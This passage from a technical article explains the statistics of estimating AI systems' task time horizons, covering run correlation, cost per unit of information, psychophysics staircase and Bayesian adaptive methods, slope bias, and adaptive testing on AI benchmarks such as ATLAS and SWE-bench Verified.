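| 99% | 4.0 | 15 | 986 |

Someone who needs only the 80% horizon can estimate it better by running tasks at the 80% point. The slope then has no first-order effect on the estimate, and the information per run is β²q(1 − q). With 100 runs, one standard error falls from a factor of 1.8 to about 1.5. The result also depends less on the shape of the curve.

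At 99%, by contrast, testing at the threshold gives a less precise estimate than the 18%/82% design. A hundred runs at the 99% point would include one failure on average, and the standard error would be a factor of about 5.3, compared with 4.0 for the 18%/82% design. But the 4.0 figure assumes that the logistic curve holds from 82% to 99%. The choice of curve can matter more than the sampling error, since the Weibull 99% horizon is only about a twentieth of the logistic one.

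A large error in human time can be a small error in the success rate. If a tester overestimates a 99% horizon by a factor of four on a curve with a slope of 0.6, the system's true success rate at the estimated length is still 97.7%, though its failure rate is more than double the intended 1%. On the same curve, if the tester overestimates the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.55, the true success rate at the estimated length is 43%. For this reason, *Influence of the slope in percentile estimation* (2024), which deals with drug doses, recommends reporting a reasonably reliable slope with every estimated target dose.

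All these errors are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the tester has hit the 18% and 82% points exactly, that the human times are correct, and that the curve is logistic, with no lapses or broken tasks. It also relies on a large-sample approximation. Vågerö and Sundberg examined designs with tests at the 10%, 50% and 90% points. With ten observations at each point, there was a 12% chance of no successes at the hardest level and no failures at the easiest, which makes the best-fitting slope infinite. With 20 at each point, the chance was 1.5%. When the slope was finite, the usual confidence intervals were fairly accurate even with ten per point.

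The least realistic assumption is that runs are independent. Before turning to that, there is a difficulty with choosing the tasks at all.

### The best tasks depend on the answer

A tester who wants to put runs at the 50% point has to guess where it is, because the test is meant to find it. The slope determines how much a wrong guess matters. The next table shows how informative a run at the guessed threshold is when the true threshold is 4, 16 or 64 times longer or shorter.

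| Error in the guessed threshold | β = 0.6 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 | 85% | 64% | 22% |
| Factor of 16 | 54% | 22% | 1.6% |
| Factor of 64 | 28% | 6% | 0.1% |

The percentages are relative to a run at the true threshold on the same curve. Choosing a task away from the threshold loses less information when the curve is shallow, because the success rate stays in the informative range over a wide span of human times.

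A wrong guess at the slope can do just as much harm when the aim is to measure both parameters. Atkinson and Woods take the best two-point design for a slope of 0.5 and apply it to a curve with a slope of 2. Its efficiency is only 5.72%, because the test points are so far apart that nearly every outcome is certain in advance. It would need about 17 times as many runs as the best design for that curve. *The Statistical Compass* likewise treats a design as optimal only around the parameter values it assumes, and recommends checking how it performs under other plausible ones.

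The natural remedy is to choose tasks as the results come in. In the basic procedure Atkinson and Woods describe, the experimenter starts from a guess at the parameters, runs one or a few trials of the design that would be best if the guess were right, re-estimates the parameters, and repeats until the estimate is precise enough or the resources run out. Psychophysicists have developed several algorithms for this.

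The formula for information also gives an upper limit on how much adaptation can gain. Suppose that a fixed suite has tasks spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one second to 30 hours. For the invented system, an average run on this suite gives 44% as much information as a run at the threshold. Even perfect adaptation with a known slope would therefore cut the number of runs by only a little more than half. If the slope were 2, the average would be 17%, and adaptation could cut the number of runs to about a sixth. Adaptation therefore helps less with recent AI systems, which have shallow slopes, than it would with systems that have steep ones.

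### Repeated runs and related tasks

Repeated runs of a system on the same task tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs agreed for 83% of system-task pairs, against about 60% expected. These overall figures understate the pattern near the threshold, because they include many tasks that are far too easy or too hard for a given system, where agreement is unsurprising. If each run had an even chance of success, six independent runs would all agree only 3% of the time, but GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

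Two runs of the same task share everything particular to that task, such as an unfamiliar software library or a misleading instruction. A second run shows whether the system can repeat its result on that task, but gives little information about other tasks of the same length.

Let ρ be the correlation between two runs by one AI system at one task, when only the task's human time is known. With m tasks of the same length and k runs at each, the variance of the observed success rate is

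p(1 − p)/(mk) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is zero, only the total number of runs matters. If ρ is 1, the variance is p(1 − p)/m, and repeating a task adds no information. GPT-5's results suggest that ρ is around two thirds. If success probabilities follow a beta distribution across tasks and average 50%, six runs of a task with that correlation will all succeed or all fail 63% of the time. In the research note for METR, Barry tried a fit with correlated runs but set the correlation to 0.1, which would reduce that figure to 9%. Nguyen and Fithian's correlation parameter is different because it measures only the correlation that remains after accounting for each task's difficulty.

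With ρ at two thirds, the invented system's 50% horizon would have these standard errors, if all the tasks were at the threshold and the slope were known:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | One standard error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 1.84 |
| 30 | 6 | 180 | 42 | 1.68 |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 45 | 1.64 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 1.54 |
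| 60 | 3 | 180 | 77 | 1.46 |
| 180 | 1 | 180 | 180 | 1.28 |

Running 60 tasks once each is better than running 30 tasks any number of times. Repeating some tasks is still worthwhile, because without repetition nobody could estimate ρ or tell an erratic system from one that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest.

Task families create the same problem one level up. According to METR, its families contain between 1 and 20 tasks. Suppose that two runs at different tasks in one family have a correlation of 0.3, an invented figure. With f tasks in a family, the last factor in the variance formula becomes

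1 + (k − 1)ρ + k(f − 1) × 0.3

For a family of 20 tasks with six runs each, this comes to 38.5, so the 120 runs carry about as much information as three independent runs. If the 20 tasks came from different families, the 120 runs would carry as much as 28. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. This gives a 20-task family about 4.5 times the weight of a family with one task, a compromise between treating its tasks as copies of each other and treating them as unrelated.

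METR's hierarchical bootstrap accounts for this, because a whole family can drop out of a resample or appear twice. Resampling only the runs would treat the tasks as fixed and make the intervals much too narrow. With eight runs per task and ρ at two thirds, ignoring the correlation understates the standard error by a factor of 2.4, even before accounting for correlation within families. No bootstrap can account for kinds of task that are missing from the suite.

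METR's interval for GPT-5 is 117 to 480 minutes. With a slope of about 0.84, roughly 75 independent runs at the 18% and 82% points would produce an interval of that width, but METR used more than a thousand. The difference comes from runs far from the threshold, repeated runs and related tasks, which suggests that choosing better tasks would narrow the interval more than repeating runs would.

### Information per unit of cost

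Runs and tasks do not cost the same, so the best balance between them depends on their prices. If adding a task costs C and each run costs c, the variance for a given budget is smallest when the number of runs per task is

k = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ at two thirds, six runs per task is best if a new task costs 72 times as much as a run. If it costs only eight times as much, two runs are enough. Testers can spread the cost of a task over every AI system they run on it, which lowers C for each system and favours more tasks over more runs.

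Psychophysicists have a related measure, the sweat factor, which Leek and colleagues take from earlier work by Taylor and Creelman. It is the number of trials multiplied by the variance of the estimate, so a lower value means a more efficient procedure. Leek and colleagues also raised a procedure's number of trials to account for failed simulations, by 5% if it needed 50 extra simulations to get 1,000 usable slopes. But the sweat factor counts all trials equally, which is reasonable for tones but not for tasks that range from seconds to days. For these, the tester should divide the information from a run by its cost.

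Suppose that each run of the invented system costs $1 plus $5 for every hour of human time.

| Human time | Success rate | Information per run | Cost per run | Information per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 0.012 | $1.08 | 1.2 |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 0.048 | $2.25 | 2.1 |
| 1 hour | 70% | 0.076 | $6 | 1.3 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.090 | $21 | 0.43 |
| 16 hours | 30% | 0.076 | $81 | 0.09 |

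A run of the four-hour task gives the most information, but the 15-minute task gives five times as much information per dollar. $2,100 pays for 100 runs of the four-hour task, which give a standard error of a factor of 1.4, or 933 runs of the 15-minute task, which give a factor of 1.16. These standard errors assume that the runs are independent.

Without the fixed charge of $1, cost would be proportional to human time. With a slope of 1 or less, information per dollar would then keep rising as tasks got shorter, and the tester would end up measuring a four-hour horizon with tasks lasting a fraction of a second, which is absurd. With a slope of 2, information per dollar would peak at a success rate of 75%.

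The advantage of the 15-minute tasks also depends on knowing the slope. An 84% success rate at 15 minutes implies a horizon of 4 hours if the slope is 0.6, 5.4 hours if it is 0.54, and 3.1 hours if it is 0.66. More runs at 15 minutes would not reduce that uncertainty. If the slope were completely unknown, the 15-minute runs would add nothing to an estimate based on four-hour tasks.

A slope shared across AI systems could supply the missing number and would make cheap tasks much more useful. But it is a poor thing to rely on at 15 minutes, which falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with human time. A tester who wants to save money on long tasks would do better with tasks of an hour or two, which cost more per unit of information but require the tester to assume less of the curve.

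## How do adaptive methods from psychophysics find a threshold?

Adaptive methods choose each task based on earlier results, so that most runs are near the threshold. Under the method of constant stimuli, which METR uses, the tester chooses all the tasks beforehand. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, gives the rule of thumb that the tasks should cover the range over which success goes from about 10% to 90%. For the invented system with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, that means tasks from 6 minutes to 156 hours, and the tester might need a preliminary experiment to find this range. The wide range lets the tester check the shape of the curve, but it wastes runs if the aim is to find a single threshold.

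### The simple staircase

Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood described the simplest adaptive method in 1948, and psychophysicists now call it the staircase. After a success the next task is one step harder, and after a failure it is one step easier. The difficulty moves towards the 50% threshold, where success and failure are equally likely, and then fluctuates around it.

Suppose a tester starts an AI system on a task that takes a human 15 minutes, then doubles the task length after each success and halves it after each failure. Every run uses a new task.

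| Run | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | Success |
| 2 | 30 minutes | Success |
| 3 | 1 hour | Success |
| 4 | 2 hours | Failure |
| 5 | 1 hour | Success |
| 6 | 2 hours | Success |
| 7 | 4 hours | Failure |
| 8 | 2 hours | Failure |
| 9 | 1 hour | Success |
| 10 | 2 hours | Failure |
| 11 | 1 hour | Success |
| 12 | 2 hours | Success |

The staircase changes direction six times, at 2, 1, 4, 1, 2 and 1 hours. The estimated threshold is the geometric mean of these turning points, 95 minutes. Levitt recommends waiting for at least six or eight turns and averaging an even number of them, so that the peaks and valleys balance. This method doesn't require a formula for the success curve, but it works best if the curve is roughly symmetric around 50%. In simulations that Levitt cites, it was more efficient than maximum likelihood for experiments of fewer than 30 trials.

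The same 12 runs give almost no information about the slope. The system succeeded at every task of up to an hour and at two of the five two-hour tasks, but failed the four-hour task. Logistic regression fits these results best with a vertical drop at two hours, which means an infinite slope.

Once a staircase reaches the threshold, most of its later runs are near it. Suppose the invented system with the four-hour horizon is tested on a staircase that changes task length by a factor of four at each step. Over many runs, about a third will be at four hours, and just under a quarter each at one hour and 16 hours. The average run then gives a little over 80% of the maximum information about the threshold, compared with 44% for tasks spread evenly from one second to 30 hours, so the staircase needs about half as many runs for the same precision. But about one run in twelve would need a 64-hour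 task, longer than any in METR's January 2026 suite.

Reaching the threshold can take many trials. A staircase that starts with a 15-second task and doubles the human time after each success needs ten successes in a row to reach four hours. Testers therefore often begin with large steps and shrink them. Levitt suggests halving the step after the first, third and seventh stretch of moves in one direction. When in doubt, it is better to start with steps that are too large, because a first step twice the ideal size loses 25% of the test's efficiency, while one half the ideal size loses close to 100%.

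Staircases can also follow a threshold that drifts as the listener tires or improves. But a listener who works out the rule can anticipate the next tone, so psychophysicists run two staircases at once and switch between them at random. Neither drift nor anticipation matters much for an AI system that starts each run with no memory of the last one.

### Aiming at other success levels

To find a threshold other than 50%, Levitt changes what counts as a reason to move. The popular two-success rule makes the task harder only after two successes in a row, and easier after any failure. These moves have probabilities p² and 1 − p², where p is the chance of success, and they balance when

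p² = 1/2, so p = 0.707

Requiring three successes gives p³ = 1/2, so p = 79.4%, and requiring four gives 84.1%. Reversing the roles of success and failure gives targets below 50%, such as 29.3% for two failures and 15.9% for four. Higher targets take longer because each move needs more runs. At its target, the two-success rule needs 1.7 runs per move on average, and the three-success rule needs 2.4.

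These targets hold when the steps are small compared with the spread of the curve. With large steps, a staircase keeps overshooting, and its average position can correspond to a different success rate. Miguel García-Pérez showed in 1998 that with equal steps the target depends on the step size, and he recommended unequal steps instead. For the two-success rule, he recommended making the step towards harder tasks about 0.55 times the step towards easier ones. The moves then balance when 0.55p² = 1 − p², which gives a target of about 80%. For the three-success rule, the recommended ratio is 0.74 and the target is 83%.

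Once the steps can differ in size, there is no need to count successes at all. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, moves after every trial, with a short step forward after a success and a longer step back after a failure. At the target, the average movement has to be zero:

p × (step forward) = (1 − p) × (step back)

The step back must therefore be p/(1 − p) times the step forward. This ratio is 3 for a target of 75%, 4 for 80%, and 9 for 90%. To find an AI system's 80% horizon, a tester could lengthen the task by 20% after each success and roughly halve it after each failure, since 1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07.

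Kaernbach argues that the weighted rule wastes less information. Under the three-success rule, two successes followed by a failure have the same effect as an immediate failure. The weighted rule for 75% counts each success, so the same sequence moves the level back one step overall, compared with three for an immediate failure. In Kaernbach's simulations, with 10,000 staircases per condition and a 50% guess rate, the weighted rule had about 5% less error than the two-success rule, which means it needed about 10% less testing time for the same precision. It was also more robust to steps that were about 30% too large or too small.

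The weighted rule's advantage is small, and the comparison slightly favored it. It aimed at 75% success and the two-success rule at 70.7%, while a trial with two alternatives is most informative about the threshold at 81%. The weighted rule's main attraction is that it can aim at any success level and still be stated in one sentence.

Two staircases with different targets can also measure the spread of the curve. Levitt tried this with five listeners, who judged whether recorded speech seemed to come from the left or the right as the delay between the ears changed. One pair of staircases aimed at 71% and 29%, and the other at 84% and 16%. The average spreads were almost the same, at 13.9 and 13.5 microseconds. But for the same number of trials, the wider pair's estimates had about 30% less variance, as expected from the formula for information about the slope.

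### Bayesian methods

A staircase chooses the next task from the last few results and ignores the rest. QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, uses all of them:

1. List the possible thresholds and give each a starting probability, called the prior. Fix the slope, guess rate and lapse rate.
2. Test at the most probable threshold.
3. Multiply the probability of each possible threshold by the chance it gave to the result that occurred. Rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
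4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, which are called the posterior.

Here is an example with five possible 50% horizons, a slope of 1 and no lapses or guesses. The AI system succeeds at a four-hour task and then fails at a 16-hour task.

| Possible 50% horizon | Prior | Chance of success at 4 hours | After success at 4 hours | After failure at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
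| 1 hour | 20% | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 50% | 40% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 80% | 32% | 26% |
| 64 hours | 10% | 94% | 19% | 6% |

The overall chance of success at four hours is 50%, the average of the third column weighted by the prior. The updated probability of a 16-hour horizon is therefore 0.2 × 0.8/0.5, or 32%. After the first success, four hours is still the most probable horizon, so QUEST in its original form would test there again. A variant that tests near the average horizon, now about nine hours on a logarithmic scale, would go to 16 hours, as in the table. After the failure there, the average falls to 5.5 hours.

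QUEST has to assume a slope, and a wrong one can bias the threshold. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* (2020) found that in tests of depth perception, the curve's spread, which determines its slope, varied more than a hundredfold across observers, from 0.03 to 3.5 in base-ten logarithmic units. Based on simulations, it recommends assuming a spread between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the population, which gives a curve somewhat shallower than the typical one.

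The Psi method, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler introduced in 1999, estimates the slope as well. Its table has one cell for each combination of threshold and slope. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one cell is certain and highest when all are equally probable. Before each trial, the method works through every stimulus it could present:

1. Calculate the chance of success, averaged over all the cells.
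2. Update the table twice, once as if the result were a success and once as if it were a failure, and note the entropy of each updated table.
3. Average the two entropies, weighted by the chances of success and failure.

The method then presents the stimulus that is expected to leave the lowest entropy. Suppose an AI system's horizon is 1, 4 or 16 hours and its slope is 0.5 or 1, with all six combinations equally probable. A four-hour task is expected to reduce the entropy by 0.120 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A one-hour or 16-hour task would be expected to reduce it by 0.099 bits, so the method picks the four-hour task.

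None of those 0.120 bits are information about the slope by itself, and even at one hour only 0.007 of the 0.099 bits are. The Psi method therefore estimates the threshold first. Once the threshold is known to be four hours, another four-hour task would add nothing, while a 15-minute task would provide 0.034 bits about the slope. The method then chooses tasks further from the threshold, without a special rule. But 0.034 bits is still little, and estimating a slope takes many trials. In Kontsevich and Tyler's simulations of a task with two alternatives, estimating the threshold to within 23% took fewer than 30 trials, and estimating the slope equally well took about 300.

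The original Psi method assumes a fixed lapse rate, and a wrong value can bias both the threshold and the slope. Prins found that estimating the lapse rate afterwards does not fix this bias, and may even worsen it, because the method has not collected the data needed for that estimate. If the method instead estimates the lapse rate during testing, it uses too many trials on very easy stimuli to measure a value that is not of interest in itself.

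Prins's solution, psi-marginal, keeps the lapse rate in the table but sums over it before calculating the entropy. A very easy trial is then worthwhile only if knowing more about lapses would reduce uncertainty about the threshold or slope. Suppose an AI system has failed one of three five-minute tasks. The failure could be a lapse or a sign of a shallow slope, and a few more very easy tasks would help distinguish the two. Those extra tasks would be less useful if the system had passed all three.

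Watson's QUEST+, from 2017, extends the Psi method to any number of parameters and allows more than two possible outcomes. In its usual form, it is designed to reduce the uncertainty about all parameters together. The table of parameter combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. With 20 values each for the threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate, it has 160,000 cells, and the computer has to go through them for every candidate stimulus.

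### Neural networks that choose the trials

Researchers have also trained neural networks in advance to choose trials, an approach that began in 2021 with Deep Adaptive Design. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on simulated experiments in which the true parameters are known. The network chooses a trial, receives the result and estimates the parameters. Its reward is the increase in the probability it assigns to the true values. After training, it chooses each new trial in a single pass, without a table. Because it learns from whole sequences of trials, it can in principle accept a less informative trial now for a better one later, whereas the Psi method looks only one trial ahead.

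On simulated observers, ALINE estimated thresholds and slopes about as accurately as QUEST+ and psi-marginal. When the goal was to measure guess and lapse rates instead, ALINE and psi-marginal did much better than QUEST+, which used its trials mainly on the threshold and slope because those were easier to learn about. ALINE tested near the threshold when the goal was to estimate thresholds and slopes, and used extremely easy or hard stimuli when it was to estimate guess and lapse rates.

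ALINE was also ten times as fast as the two older methods. This speed helps when a listener is waiting for the next tone, but it hardly matters when a run takes an AI system an hour. Looking further ahead also didn't make ALINE's threshold and slope estimates noticeably better.

A newer network, IMBUE, is more useful because it learns from the results of earlier participants as well as the current one. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced this network, which builds on ALINE. As the current participant's results arrive, a filter scores how well each earlier participant's data fit them and drops the data that seem irrelevant. During training, about 70% of the earlier participants resembled the current one.

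Zhao and colleagues tested IMBUE on 500 simulated observers with 30 trials each. Without earlier data, it was about as accurate as ALINE, QUEST+ and psi-marginal. With data from five similar participants, its error was lower from the second trial onwards, though the gap narrowed towards the end. With data from five unrelated participants, it did about as well as the methods that had no earlier data. Adding the earlier results to ALINE's input did not help even when the participants were similar, and made its estimates worse when they were not.

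In AI testing, a developer's previously released AI systems could serve as the earlier participants. But the comparison favours IMBUE somewhat, because each earlier participant contributed 30 trials, giving IMBUE 150 more results than the other methods had. A tester could also summarise those results as a prior for QUEST+, which Zhao and colleagues did not try. Their filter also works least well in the first few trials, when earlier data would help most, because there are few new results to check that data against.

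### Why adaptive slopes come out too steep

Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005) advise against fitting a whole curve to results from a staircase that was run to find a threshold, because a method that concentrates on one point collects poor data about the rest of the curve. The slope estimates are imprecise and, on average, too steep.

A staircase of two runs is enough to show this. Take an AI system that succeeds at 74% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 26% of four-hour tasks. The tester starts at one hour. If the system succeeds, the second task takes four hours, and the tester never tries a 15-minute task but assumes that the system would have passed it. If the system fails, the tester does try a 15-minute task, and the system succeeds 74% of the time. Over many repetitions, the average estimate for 15-minute tasks is

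0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 74% = 87%

By the same reasoning, the average estimate for four-hour tasks is 13% instead of 26%. A curve through these averages is nearly twice as steep as the true one.

In longer staircases, most of the lengths near the threshold do get tested, but good and bad luck have different consequences. If the system fails a 15-minute task, the staircase moves to an easier task, which the system will probably pass, and soon returns to 15 minutes. If it succeeds, the staircase moves towards the threshold and may stay there for a while. An unlucky start at 15 minutes therefore tends to get corrected by further runs, while a lucky one may stand. Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, express this in a formula for the bias of the observed success rate at a given difficulty:

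bias = −Cov(number of trials, observed success rate)/(expected number of trials)

The numerator is the covariance, which is negative if a higher observed success rate goes with fewer trials at that difficulty. This happens on easy tasks and makes the estimated success rate too high, while on hard tasks the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In an extreme case, where a tester repeats a 15-minute task once after a failure but never after a success, the estimate averages 84% when the true rate is 74%. In a fixed design, the covariance is zero because the number of trials doesn't depend on the results.

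The bias shrinks slowly as staircases get longer. In simulations of simple staircases, the typical fitted slope was still 10 to 20% too steep after 100 trials, and smaller steps made the bias worse. The bias comes from using the same results to choose difficulties and to fit the curve, not from concentrating trials near the threshold. If the tester tries each difficulty twice, uses only the first result to choose the next difficulty and fits the curve only to the second, the systematic steepness disappears, but half the trials are left out of the fit.

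For a time horizon, a slope error of this size matters at every success level except 50%. If the true slope is 0.6 and the fit gives 0.72, the estimated 80% horizon is almost 50% too long. Lapses have the opposite effect, making the fitted slope too low if the fit ignores them. In a test with both problems, the two errors could cancel, but only by luck.

Kristensen and colleagues compared staircases with fixed designs in simulated groups of 25 to 100 people, each with 25 to 100 trials. The staircases generally gave more biased slope estimates, and the total error in the slope was larger, especially in small samples. For the 50% threshold, the staircases were slightly better when everyone had the same curve and about as good as fixed designs when their curves differed. They conclude that an adaptive design needs fewer trials to estimate the threshold but may need more to estimate the slope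 accurately.

Their simulations may exaggerate the problem. With the parameters they chose, success ranged only from about 56% at the weakest stimulus to 86% at the strongest. The staircases aimed at 50%, just below that range, so they kept reaching the weakest stimulus. A staircase with stimulus levels on both sides of its target would have collected better data about the slope.

One remedy is to correct the estimate afterwards. Chaudhuri and Merfeld (2013) did this by fitting adaptive data with a bias-reduced method, which adjusts for the error expected from maximum likelihood in small samples. Another is to choose trials from the start that help estimate the slope, as Levitt's paired staircases and the Psi method do.

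### Does a Bayesian posterior avoid the bias?

A Bayesian has a ready reply to all this, which is that the way the tester chose the tasks makes no difference to the posterior. The probability of a whole test is a product of two parts:

P(results given tasks and curve) × P(choice of tasks given earlier results)

The tester chose each task by a rule that uses only the earlier results, so the second part is the same for every possible curve and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Kristensen and colleagues likewise note that the likelihood has the same form for a staircase as for a fixed design. If a staircase and a fixed design produce the same results on the same tasks, a Bayesian should draw the same conclusion from both.

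The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that estimates from adaptive data are unbiased. An estimate is biased if its average over many repeated tests of one system differs from that system's true slope. Across many systems whose slopes follow the prior, 90% of the posterior's 90% intervals will contain the true slope, but the intervals can still be too high for systems with shallow slopes and too low for those with steep ones.

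The guarantee also depends on the prior, especially when the data are not very informative. In the 12-run staircase above, the fit keeps improving as the assumed slope increases, however steep it gets. A Bayesian estimate of the slope would be finite, but it would depend heavily on where the prior ruled out steeper slopes. The prior matters less for threshold estimates, because a staircase or QUEST soon collects enough data near the threshold to outweigh a moderately wrong prior. But if the prior gives the true threshold zero probability, no amount of data can correct it.

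An early lapse can do similar damage for a while. In the five-horizon example, the prior gave a 70% chance that the horizon was four hours or more. If the system had failed a 15-minute first task because of a garbled command, that chance would have dropped to 23% with no allowance for lapses, or to 38% with an assumed lapse rate of 5%. The simple staircase is less sensitive in this case, because it would have moved to a task of seven and a half minutes and returned to 15 minutes after one success.

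The Bayesian reply fails when the assumed curve is wrong. Suppose an AI system has a true slope of 1, a location of four hours and a lapse rate of 10%, so its success curve crosses 50% at 3.2 hours. Two testers assume the right slope but no lapses, and each tests the system thousands of times at a single task length.

| Tester's tasks | Observed success | Estimated 50% horizon | Estimated 80% horizon |
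|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 1.4 hours | 21 minutes |
| 4 hours | 45% | 3.3 hours | 49 minutes |
| True value | | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |

Both testers used Bayes' theorem correctly and started from the same prior, yet each is almost certain of a different answer. When no curve in the table is the true one, the posterior concentrates on whichever curve fits best at the difficulties the tester chose, so the choice of tasks affects the result.

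In this example, adaptive testing has the advantage at 50%. It tests near the threshold and hardly needs the rest of the curve, so its 50% horizon is nearly right. But its 80% horizon is more than one and a half times the true 30 minutes, and the error can't be detected from its data, which include none of the easy tasks where lapses would show. A weighted staircase aimed at 80% would measure that horizon better, because it would settle near the true value without any assumption about the lapse rate.

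## How well does adaptive testing work on AI benchmarks?

Adaptive tests can reproduce an AI system's result on a whole benchmark from a few dozen questions. In the clearest comparison with random selection, adaptive selection roughly halved the number of questions needed. Nearly all the evidence comes from replaying stored answers. The weakest part of the method is the calibration required beforehand.

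Most of these studies use computerized adaptive testing, which comes from educational exams. It is a loop:

1. Calibrate the benchmark. A group of AI systems answers every question, or item, and the tester fits an item response theory (IRT) model to the answers. This gives each item a difficulty, and in some versions also a discrimination and a guess rate.
2. Give the new system a provisional ability, usually the average.
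3. Pick the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability.
4. Update the ability estimate from all the answers so far.
5. Return to step 3, until the standard error falls below a set value or the test reaches its maximum length.

Suppose abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every item has a discrimination of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the system gets it right, its estimated ability rises to 0.41, and the next item has a difficulty close to that. If the system gets the second item wrong, the estimate falls to 0.06. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes at least 40 items. If every item had a discrimination of 2, ten would be enough.

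A staircase procedure in a hearing test needs no calibration, because the experimenter already knows how loud each tone is and can play it again. On an AI benchmark, testers have to estimate each item's difficulty from other systems' answers. They also use each item only once, because a system usually gets the same result on a second attempt. Computerized adaptive testing therefore needs a large bank of items, and any error in their estimated difficulties carries over into the ability estimate.

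### Savings on question-answering benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, using a system they built called ATLAS. They used stored answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI systems, to calibrate five benchmarks on between 3,467 and 4,680 systems each. They then simulated the test on a further 386 to 521 systems by looking up the stored answer to each item ATLAS picked. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative. In its strictest setting, it gives at least 30 items and at most 500, stopping within that range once the standard error reaches 0.1.

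The error in the next table is the average gap between the short test's ability estimate and the estimate from the whole item bank, on a scale where most systems lie between −3 and 3. Three of the random-item figures were calculated from the efficiency scores that Li and colleagues published.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items ATLAS used | ATLAS error | Error with 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
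| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.24 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.17 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.10 |
| ARC (school science) | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.18 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

ATLAS used 89 to 99% fewer items than the full banks, so the advertised saving of up to 90% is conservative. But a random subset also saves items, and the random subsets in this comparison always had 100 items, however few ATLAS used. If random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, a random subset as small as ATLAS's would have an error of about 0.38 on HellaSwag (41 items), more than twice that of ATLAS, and 0.18 on GSM8K (70 items), where the gain from adaptation is small.

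The gain can disappear when the aim is to predict the percentage score on the full benchmark. On GSM8K, ATLAS was off by 3.9 percentage points on average, against 2.6 for the 100 random items, a gap too large to be explained by the difference in test length. ATLAS was also slightly further off than the random items on TruthfulQA and ARC, though it used fewer items. ATLAS is less useful for predicting a benchmark score, which counts all items equally, than for estimating ability.

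ATLAS also seems to be less precise than its stopping rule implies. A standard error of 0.1 corresponds to an average error of about 0.08. The errors on TruthfulQA and ARC are close to that, but those on the other three benchmarks are nearly twice as large. One cause may be that Li and colleagues' formula for information ignores guessing, although their IRT model includes a guess rate. With a guess rate of 25%, an item that a system has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides only 44% of the information the formula indicates, so the test would stop too early. Guessing can't explain the result on GSM8K, where systems write out their own answers.

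### Comparisons at the same length

Bulut (2026) ran the cleanest comparison in *Model or Scaffold?*, using the results of 166 submissions to the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 tasks based on real bug reports and requests in open-source Python projects, and each submission combines a language model with the software around it. Bulut split the submissions at random into five groups, estimated task difficulties from four of them with a Rasch model, and replayed short tests on the fifth. The table shows how closely abilities estimated from the short tests correlated with those estimated from all 500 tasks.

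| Tasks | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With 25 adaptive tasks, the predicted success rate on the full benchmark was off by 3.2 percentage points on average. With 25 random tasks, it was off by 4.8 points when Bulut scored them with the Rasch model and by 7.0 points when the prediction was the share of tasks completed. Assuming again that random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, matching the adaptive test would take about 56 random tasks scored with the Rasch model. Rasch scoring reduces the error on random tasks by a similar proportion, and it requires only known difficulties, not adaptation. Comparing an adaptive test with the raw score on random tasks therefore overstates the benefit of adaptation, because part of the gain comes from the scoring.

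Adaptive testing has a smaller advantage over a carefully chosen fixed subset than over a random one. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to summaries, translations and other outputs that are scored between 0 and 1 rather than pass or fail. Using stored results for 21 AI systems, they repeatedly set aside four, calibrated the test on the other 17 and tried to rank the four with about 20 items each. They measured success by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Over nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, the adaptive test averaged 0.75, the same number of random items 0.62, and a fixed subset of the most discriminating items 0.71. If there are no ties, these correspond to about 88%, 81% and 86% of pairs in the right order. The adaptive test and the fixed subset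 each came first in four of the nine combinations.

The adaptive test has an advantage that τ does not measure. It keeps testing until there is 95% confidence in the order of each pair of neighbours in the ranking, favouring the cheaper system in an uncertain pair, and reports a tie if the budget runs out first. When it reported an order, that order was right 99% of the time. However, it reported ties for 51% of pairs, while the full results left only 26% undecided.

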